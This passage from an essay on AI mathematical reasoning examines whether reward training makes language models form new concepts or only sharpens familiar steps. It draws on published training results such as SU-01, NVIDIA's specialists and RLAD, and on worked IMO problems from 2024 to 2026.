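SU-01 is a much smaller open system, and its developers published scores from every stage of training. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started from P1-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its makers had already trained it with reinforcement learning on physics olympiad problems, so it was not a pretrained base model. It was good at finding answers but poor at writing proofs.

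In the first stage, the model learned to imitate a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which wrote solutions, criticisms of its own solutions, and corrected versions. Li and colleagues kept 338,000 of these texts, each at most 8,192 tokens long, and trained the model on them four times. Each pass began with the texts that the starting model predicted least well. In a preliminary experiment with other data, this order preserved much more of the model's earlier ability than a random order did.

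They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step used 128 problems with eight rollouts per problem, for a total of about 200,000 rollouts, or 4 percent of the number used to train R1-Zero. For the first 96 steps, the reward depended only on the final answer. For the other 104, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each mathematics solution as a whole, 1 or 0.

Li and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the model before this training began. During the last 104 steps, when exactly one of eight rollouts earned the reward, they stored that proof and reused it in later updates until the model solved the problem in at least half of its attempts. They also turned failed proofs into new exercises in which the model had to find and repair the fault.

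The table gives the scores in percent. AnswerBench checks final answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro grades whole proofs for the two ProofBench sets.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitation | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After reward for answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After reward for proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
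| With checking and revision at test time | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Imitation made the model worse at finding answers but better at writing proofs. Rewarding answers then improved its proofs as well, which fits Wen and colleagues' earlier argument that rewarding answers also favours sound reasoning. The last stage of training, which rewarded proofs, helped almost only on the advanced set, where the gain was worth about four complete solutions out of 30 problems.

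On the advanced set, the two reward stages account for 23 of the 32 points gained in training. Reward might not have added as many points without the imitation stage, because the imitated texts had already taught the model to write and check proofs. The reward for proofs also came from another model that had learned to grade them, so SU-01 could have gained some of that model's knowledge from its grades. Still, SU-01 scored slightly higher on the advanced set than the model it had imitated, at 38.1 percent against 34.3 percent.

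These scores come from single attempts, so they can't distinguish sharpening from expansion. Doing so would require running both P1 and the version trained only by imitation several hundred times on each problem, with the same grader and preferably with people checking the rare successes.

SU-01's IMO score depends heavily on how the model is run. On the 2025 problems it earned 21 points in direct generation, enough for bronze, and 35 when it could check and revise its proofs over many rounds. In that procedure, a proof had to pass five checks in a row, and the software could start up to ten separate runs per problem. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because an automatic grader gave the 21 points, while the 35 are the lowest marks from three human gold medallists. The 2025 problems had also been public for months when Li and colleagues trained the model, although they filtered known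 test problems out of the data. On the newer 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the same procedure raised the score from 15 to 35.

### What a score leaves out

A gold medal could come from better pretraining data, imitation of a stronger model, reward training, or more computing during the contest. To isolate the effect of reward training, developers would have to test the model from before that training with the same search, number of tokens and graders. OpenAI, Google, Huawei and Xiaohongshu have published no such comparison for their 2025 and 2026 entries. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu plans to release dots-note-3.0 openly, but outsiders would also need the model from before reward training to make the comparison.

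NVIDIA came closest to this test. Moshkov and colleagues trained two specialists, each starting from the released Nemotron model, one by imitating 415,000 examples of proving and grading and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one to three of four attempts. They ran each model through up to eight rounds of search on 30 olympiad-level problems. In the table, a problem counts as accepted if the model's own verifier approved a proof. The final scores come from the three closed models and include the best available proof for every problem.

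| Model | Accepted after one round | Accepted after eight rounds | Final score out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 5 | 23 | 162 |
| Trained by imitation | 10 | 21 | 165 |
| Trained by reward | 7 | 23 | 180 |

The released model caught up in the number of accepted problems, much as base models catch up in pass@k with more attempts. But its proofs were worse and its verifier was the most lenient of the three, so the equal counts overstate how far it caught up. The reward-trained model's 18-point lead equals between two and three complete solutions.

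Imitation and reward also helped with different problems. In the first round of the combined system, the reward-trained model was the only judge, and it accepted proofs from the two specialists for 18 problems. For seven of these, the accepted proofs came only from the reward-trained model, and for five, only from the imitation-trained one. Doubling the reward-trained model's attempts to 256 produced accepted proofs for only one of those five. The released model's 128 attempts produced none for problems that the reward-trained model had missed, so there is no sign of the lost coverage that Yue and colleagues found in smaller models.

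The released model had already been through NVIDIA's general post-training, so the experiment measures what a second course of reward training added to a capable model. Measuring the whole path from pretraining to a medal would require putting the pretrained Nemotron through the same eight rounds. The pretrained model would probably do badly at first for reasons unrelated to mathematics, because it has not practiced following the instructions or grading its own proofs. A short course of imitation on easy problems could teach it the format, and its remaining failures would then be better evidence of what it couldn't prove.

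## Whether olympiad solutions show abstraction or fuzzy deduction

An olympiad score doesn't show how a system found its proofs. The system may have used abstraction, forming or finding a concept that wasn't given in the problem but made it tractable. Or it may have used fuzzy deduction, reaching the proof without a new concept by chaining familiar steps, each chosen because similar steps had worked on similar problems.

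The distinction matters for reward training because sharpening in mathematics would look roughly like better fuzzy deduction, with a model picking the right familiar step more often. It would be better evidence of expansion if a reward-trained model regularly formed concepts that its base model almost never formed. Most of the proofs below come from closed systems, so outsiders can study the proofs but not the training that produced them. The one training experiment, RLAD, used small open models.

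### What each reading predicts

| | If systems use abstraction | If systems use fuzzy deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Mostly slips in long proofs | Mostly problems where no familiar step makes progress, even if the solution is short |
| Style | Proofs built around an intermediate idea | Long calculations and many separate cases |
| Unfamiliar problems | Success survives new names and settings | Success drops when the surface changes |

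None of these signs is conclusive. A short, elegant proof may come from memory, and a system with no reason to save time may write a long proof even if it had the idea for a short one. The finished proof also doesn't show whether the system found a concept on its first attempt or after a thousand.

Tests on unfamiliar problems are easier to control. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li proposes such a test based on the Natural Number Game, in which players prove basic facts of arithmetic in a formal language. Li's version renames the identifiers, so a prover has to work from the given definitions and axioms instead of matching familiar names.

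Failures are most informative when a hint repairs them. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* describes such a case from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Contestants had to prove that a polynomial of degree n has a nonreal root, given a condition on all its divisors of a smaller degree k. Most solutions start by reducing the problem to n = k + 1. This is enough because, if all the roots were real, any k + 1 of them would give a smaller polynomial that meets the same conditions.

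Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, two closed models of the time, never proposed this step in dozens of samples, even when asked only to list useful observations. But when asked directly whether the step made sense, o4-mini-high correctly explained why it did. The post suggests that developers had trained these models mostly on problems with short answers, where such reductions are rare. Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved the problem.

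### Euclid's algorithm on a blackboard

Problem 1 of the IMO (2026) starts with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers greater than 1 and replaces them with their greatest common divisor (gcd) and their least common multiple (lcm) divided by that gcd. Contestants had to prove that he always ends with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number doesn't depend on his choices.

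If he picks 12 and 18, their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so he writes 6 and 6. The next move turns these into 6 and 1. The remaining 6 is the gcd of the first two numbers, but this doesn't always happen. Starting from 64 and 16, whose gcd is 16, he gets 16 and 4, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 1.

The pattern becomes clear in the exponents of the primes. Since 64 is 2⁶ and 16 is 2⁴, the exponents of 2 go through

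(6, 4) → (4, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 0)

Each move keeps the smaller exponent and replaces the larger one with the difference. This is Euclid's method for finding a gcd by repeated subtraction, and it ends with the gcd of the exponents, here 2. The same thing happens to every prime at once, so *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2026) shows that the exponent of each prime in the last number is the gcd of its exponents in all the starting numbers, whatever order Confucius chooses. The process has to stop because a move on two numbers with a common factor reduces the product of the board, and any other move adds a permanent 1.

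Problem 1 doesn't mention exponents, so a solver has to supply them. But every trained contestant knows that a gcd takes the smaller exponent of each prime and an lcm the larger. Looking at the exponents is a standard first try, and after that the subtraction is visible in a small example. The solver is probably recognizing a known concept rather than forming a new one. That still counts as abstraction if the definition includes finding a suitable concept, so a correct solution is consistent with both abstraction and fuzzy deduction. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists full marks on the problem for all six members of the UK team, so it wasn't hard for people either.

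### A brute-force proof and a snail

The case for fuzzy deduction first rested on AlphaProof. The hardest problem it solved in 2024 was Problem 6, which asked contestants to show that any function with one property also has another. People usually first prove general facts about the function, for instance that it never gives two inputs the same output, and then build on them. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, which amounted to a long, tedious case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembles AlphaProof's.

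AlphaProof failed on that year's two combinatorics problems. In one of them, a snail named Turbo has to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Each time Turbo meets a monster, he returns to the top, but he remembers where it was. Solvers must find how many attempts he needs to be sure of crossing.

The answer is three, whatever the size of the board. Turbo uses the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If it isn't at the edge, he then walks down beside it, steps underneath it, and continues down its column, which can't contain another monster. Only a monster in the square he crosses diagonally below the first one can stop him. If there is one, the matching square on the other side is safe, because that row has only one monster. When the first monster is at the edge, he needs a staircase-shaped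 route instead.

This problem takes little calculation or advanced knowledge, but a solver has to see that finding a monster in a column means the column's other cells are safe. Epoch AI sampled o4-mini-high 100 times on the problem and got no correct solutions. A system that mainly chains familiar steps would have trouble with this kind of problem. Epoch AI identifies abstraction, creativity and the number of steps as three qualities that make olympiad problems hard. AlphaProof had shown that it could handle a large number of steps.

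*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) similarly describes o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model, as an "erudite, vibes-based solver" that knows a great deal but lacks precision and creativity. This is close to fuzzy deduction, but o3-mini dates from early 2025.

### Six problems in 2025

OpenAI's and Google's systems both solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and failed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examines each problem. It uses Chen's difficulty ratings, in which 5 is easy for an olympiad contestant and 50 is "brutal".

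| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Replaced a simple visual step with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Worked through a long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Followed the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Followed the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Followed the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed to find the right number |

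Problem 3 can be solved by a familiar route. A function f from positive integers to positive integers has the property that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b, and contestants had to find how large f(n) can get compared with n. The obvious first step is to set b = a. Since f(a) divides any power of itself, it must also divide aᵃ. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the remaining steps, which lead to the limit f(n) ≤ 4n. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025) recalls solving the problem in about an hour, although he usually feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours.

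Problem 1 concerned lines covering a triangular array of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. OpenAI's and Google's systems proved the same reduction with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. Both proofs contain the main idea, the reduction to a smaller case, and lack only the short way of justifying it, even though their style looks like fuzzy deduction.

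Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 board so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered, uses more tiles than necessary. On a 4 × 4 board it takes six tiles, three on each side of the diagonal. Five are enough if the uncovered squares are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows, because a single 2 × 2 tile then covers the centre and four dominoes cover the rest. On the full board, the diagonal arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best arrangement takes 2,112.

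No language model found that number, according to Epoch AI. This is more informative than a flawed proof would have been, because systems that had the right idea but made an error in a long argument should still have found the better arrangement. Their failure fits the prediction that fuzzy deduction fails when the obvious step doesn't lead to a solution.

Most human contestants also failed the sixth problem, however. Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, notes that the two systems tied with 46 students, who all had nearly full marks on the first five problems and at most one point on the sixth. Those students are presumably capable of abstraction, so failing one very hard problem is weak evidence that the systems weren't.

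Epoch AI's main conclusion is more modest and better supported. The 2025 contest had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been rated 50. A moderately good system and a nearly brilliant one would therefore have received the same score. Earlier models could already solve problems as hard as those the 2025 systems solved, including a USAMO problem rated 30. Each system had to submit one complete proof per problem, so on this account the advance was in reliability, which would count as sharpening in this debate.

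### The dispute over checkable proofs

OpenAI presented its 2025 result as more than a gain in reliability. In its announcement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it said the problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking" and described its method as general. A member of the team told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models had been good at tasks with one correct number, whereas a proof may be mostly right or badly presented. The team saw writing proofs as closer to the work people want done.

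Critics online disputed both parts of this. They pointed out that a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by a program, so mathematics isn't a good example of a task that is hard to verify. They also suggested that training might have taught the model something like an internal proof checker, which would help in mathematics but not in areas where experts disagree about what counts as success. Defenders replied that "hard to verify" meant harder than checking a numerical answer. An expert takes much longer to grade pages of prose than to compare two numbers, even if a formal check exists in principle.

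Others argued that the problems had never required new concepts. One critic had expected language models to succeed because olympiad problems, though challenging, can be solved with routine techniques. The critic thought the timing depended mainly on how much effort developers put in. The opposing view was that success in 2025, rather than years later, should still make people more confident that models will eventually do original work.

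The ease of checking a proof doesn't directly show whether finding it took abstraction. A program can verify a proof in a second even if its main idea took mathematicians a century to find. A checker also lets developers reward rare successes, so if the critics are right that proofs are checkable, it is more likely that reward could teach a model to find new concepts in mathematics. The argument about routine techniques is more relevant, and it depends on the problems themselves.

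### The hardest problems of 2026

By 2026 several systems had reportedly solved all six problems, including closed models and a prover that worked with the open Kimi K3. A gold medal alone would have been weak evidence either way, because contestants can win one without solving every problem. One member of the UK team won gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and a single point on Problem 6. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, scored 30 in tests by a company that makes programming tools. Solutions to Problems 3 and 6 are better evidence, since only one of the six UK contestants solved either of them.

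In Problem 3, Liu and Xiang share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at all the marks and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The task is to find how much of the stick Liu can guarantee himself.

Chen describes a natural approach that fails even though each step seems sensible. Xiang repeatedly looks at the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or trims it to the length of the second longest. Chen gives a stick in five pieces on which every strategy of this kind falls short.

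The successful approach compares whole groups of pieces. Suppose Liu has cut the stick into lengths in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Xiang compares the piece of length 4 with the other two, which add up to 3. He cuts it into lengths 1, 2 and 1, which makes two pairs of equal pieces and leaves one piece of length 1. Each player gets one piece from each pair and Liu gets the leftover piece, so Liu ends with 4/7 of the stick and Xiang with 3/7.

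Xiang can do something similar whatever Liu does. With n cuts, Liu makes n + 1 pieces, from which one can choose 2ⁿ⁺¹ different groups, counting the empty one. Their total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two of them must differ by at most

1 / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

Removing pieces that are in both groups doesn't change this difference. Xiang then matches the groups against each other and cuts all the remaining pieces in half. Liu's best defence is to make each piece twice as long as the one before, which keeps the total lengths of any two groups as far apart as possible and guarantees him 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

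The final counting step uses the pigeonhole principle, which Chen calls standard here. A model could have learned it from thousands of solutions. It is harder to think of applying it to all possible groups of pieces in a game about single pieces. Proving that Liu's defence works can also require a change of level. Chen notes that one proof by induction succeeds only if the solver first states a more general claim about every possible division of the stick. Generalizing a claim to make it easier to prove is a common form of abstraction, but it is also a well-known technique.

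Problem 6 is a better test. It defines a sequence in which each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor with every earlier term. Starting from 15, the sequence is

15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, …

Contestants had to prove that the gaps in every such sequence repeat. Here they repeat every eight terms, with each term 30 more than the one eight places earlier, because the sequence consists of all the numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15.

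The key idea in Chen's proof is that some terms are redundant. For example, the term 42 has the prime factors 2, 3 and 7, and the earlier term 18 has only 2 and 3. Any number that shares a prime factor with 18 therefore shares one with 42, so 42 adds no restriction. The solver has to define this kind of redundancy and then show that only finitely many primes divide the remaining terms.

To do so, Chen takes a later term divisible by a prime p larger than the square of the first term. He removes p and, if the result is too small, repeatedly multiplies it by a prime that divides both terms. One of the resulting numbers falls between the two terms. It belongs to the sequence, and all its prime factors also divide the later term, so the later term is redundant.

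It is easy to choose the wrong concept. Chen reports that some of the contest's coordinators tried to ignore the order of the numbers and prove a statement only about sets of primes. That statement was false. A solver has to discard most information about the terms but keep their sizes.

The proof depends on the notion of a redundant term, which isn't in the problem. A system that writes such a proof has produced an abstraction, at least in the sense defined here. This is evidence against the view that olympiad systems can only carry out calculations, but it doesn't show that the system forms such concepts readily. Looking for conditions that follow from other conditions is a familiar habit in mathematics, and a model may have tried it along with many worse ideas.

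This possibility matters in long searches. The 312 million tokens that NVIDIA's system used on this problem could contain many candidate concepts. If a model generates the right one once in a thousand attempts and the system identifies it as useful, the final proof will contain a real abstraction produced by fuzzy suggestions and selection. Human mathematicians may work in a similar way more often than one would guess from their published proofs.

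The two readings therefore differ mainly in how often a model finds the concept it needs. Researchers could measure this by sampling the openings of several hundred attempts at Problem 6 from open models before and after reward training, and counting how many introduce redundant terms or an equivalent idea. They could also give both versions of a model the idea as a hint. If the earlier version then completed the proof as often as the later one, reward training would have improved the choice of concept rather than the ability to use it.

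### Training a model to write abstractions

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, trained this choice directly. They use two language models. One reads a problem and writes a short piece of advice, which they call a reasoning abstraction. The other tries to solve the problem with the advice in front of it. The reward for the advice is how often the solver succeeds:

reward for an abstraction = average success rate of solutions written with it

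The model writing the advice could earn this reward by giving away the answer, so Qu and colleagues told it not to reveal the solution and had another model check. The solver could also learn to ignore the advice. To prevent this, they included some problems without advice during training and gave no reward for solving them, so the solver could gain only by using the advice.

One example, about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025, comes close to the 2026 blackboard problem. The abstraction the model generates is to represent each divisor by the exponents of its primes, which turns the condition into one about the largest exponent of each prime. A solver given this abstraction would have most of what it needed for Confucius's game. But the technique is standard, and Qu and colleagues also count useful lemmas and warnings about common mistakes as abstractions. Their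 method mainly rewards finding a suitable known idea rather than inventing a new one.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The starting solver was Qwen3-1.7B, a thinking model distilled from a larger one. The hard set contains olympiad-level problems that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved at most 10 percent of the time. Each accuracy with abstractions is an average over four abstractions per problem.

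| Solver | AIME 2025, without | AIME 2025, with | Hard set, without | Hard set, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary reward training | 37.9 | 34.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| RLAD | 38.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 24.8 |

Abstractions helped the RLAD solver but hurt the ordinary reward-trained one on AIME, so a solver seems to have to learn how to use them. RLAD with abstractions scored 4.6 points higher on AIME and 3.1 points higher on the hard set than ordinary reward training without them. These gains are useful, but the rise on AIME from 37.9 to 42.5 percent is a relative improvement of about 12 percent, far below the 44 percent that Qu and colleagues claim in their introduction.

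They also found that, with the same total number of solutions, sampling several abstractions and several solutions for each gave a higher pass@k than sampling without abstractions (87 percent versus 82 percent at the largest budget). This suggests that varied ideas help more than repeated attempts once the obvious approach has failed. But the difference is only one or two AIME problems, and more varied answers are also more likely to include a lucky guess.

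The origin of the abstractions is less clear. Before any reward training, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the advice-writing model on abstractions by o4-mini, a much stronger closed model, keeping only those that had helped a solver. The model therefore learned to write abstractions partly by imitation, and later training reinforced advice that worked. The small model's advice raised o4-mini's own accuracy on AIME from 80.4 to 85.8 percent, but some of that advice may reflect what the small model had learned from o4-mini.

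RLAD is still good evidence that reward can affect how a model chooses an idea separately from how it carries the idea out. To measure what the reward added, researchers would need to check whether the final model's suggestions ever appear in a large sample from the version trained only by imitation.

### Problems with no known solution

The proposer of every olympiad problem knew a solution to it, and contest committees choose problems that a student can solve in a few hours. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who points out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, consists of problems that nobody has solved, which avoids the suspicion that a model has seen the proof.

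The largest collection of claimed results is *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), in which OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without one could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. Outside mathematicians have had little time to do this since the release, so 722 is the number of claimed discoveries, not confirmed ones.

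A confirmed new theorem need not contain a new concept. Many experts have tried and failed to settle some open questions, but other questions remain open because few people have worked on them. A model trained on the literature of several fields might settle a neglected question by combining two known lemmas. The proof could be valuable mathematics and still be fuzzy deduction. Mathematicians would have to judge whether each proof introduces an idea that others can use elsewhere.

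A new concept also wouldn't show that reward training produced it. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a correct proof of some open conjecture, and Lean checks every attempt. In 200,000 attempts, it would find a proof about 86 percent of the time. If reward training had raised the chance to 1 in 1,000, the trained model would need only 2,000 attempts for the same result. The published proof might be identical in both cases, even though pretraining and search were enough in the first and reward training cut the number of attempts by a factor of 100 in the second.

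The choice of problems can also mislead. If developers try 10,000 open questions and have a 1 percent chance on each, they can expect about 100 successes. To assess those successes, readers need to know how many problems the model tried and how much computing each received. A fixed list of open problems would help with this, and with comparing models before and after reward training, because nobody could choose the problems after seeing the results.

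### A model with no human mathematics

One proposed test would remove imitation almost entirely. A system would have to solve more than 95 percent of olympiad problems without having seen any human proofs, human problems or libraries of theorems. It would receive each problem only at the time of the test, written in terms of the basic axioms of set theory. In the strictest version, it could not learn from any human text, but it could practice on problems it generated itself.

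Under these conditions, even the blackboard problem would be very hard. Set theory doesn't come with numbers, so the system would have to work out their properties from the definitions in the problem. It would also have to arrive at primes, factorisation and exponents by abstraction and find them useful enough to reason with, whereas a trained student would already recognise them.

The high threshold matters because some problems may need surprisingly few concepts. A system that solved a quarter of them might have solved only those that can be done by symbol manipulation. The same doubt applies to an easier version of the test, which asks the system to prove Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than elements. The usual proof matches each element x with a subset f(x), then forms the set of elements that don't belong to their own subset. The matching can't include this set. The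 idea was profound when Cantor had it, but the proof is so short that a search might find it without anything like his understanding.

Passing the full test would be very strong evidence that learning from reward can produce mathematical concepts without human examples, as it produced board game strategy in AlphaZero. Failing would be much weaker evidence that it can't, because no person has reinvented number theory from the axioms alone, and every olympiad contestant learns from earlier mathematicians. The test also excludes pretraining, the starting point that makes language models useful, so it can't determine what reward adds to a pretrained model.

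The test suggested earlier, in which developers remove one method from the pretraining text, would address that question better. They could remove every use of prime exponents, for example, and then reward the model for solving problems about divisors. If the trained model began to use prime exponents, but the base model never did in a very large number of samples, reward training would have led the model to a concept it had not learned by imitation.
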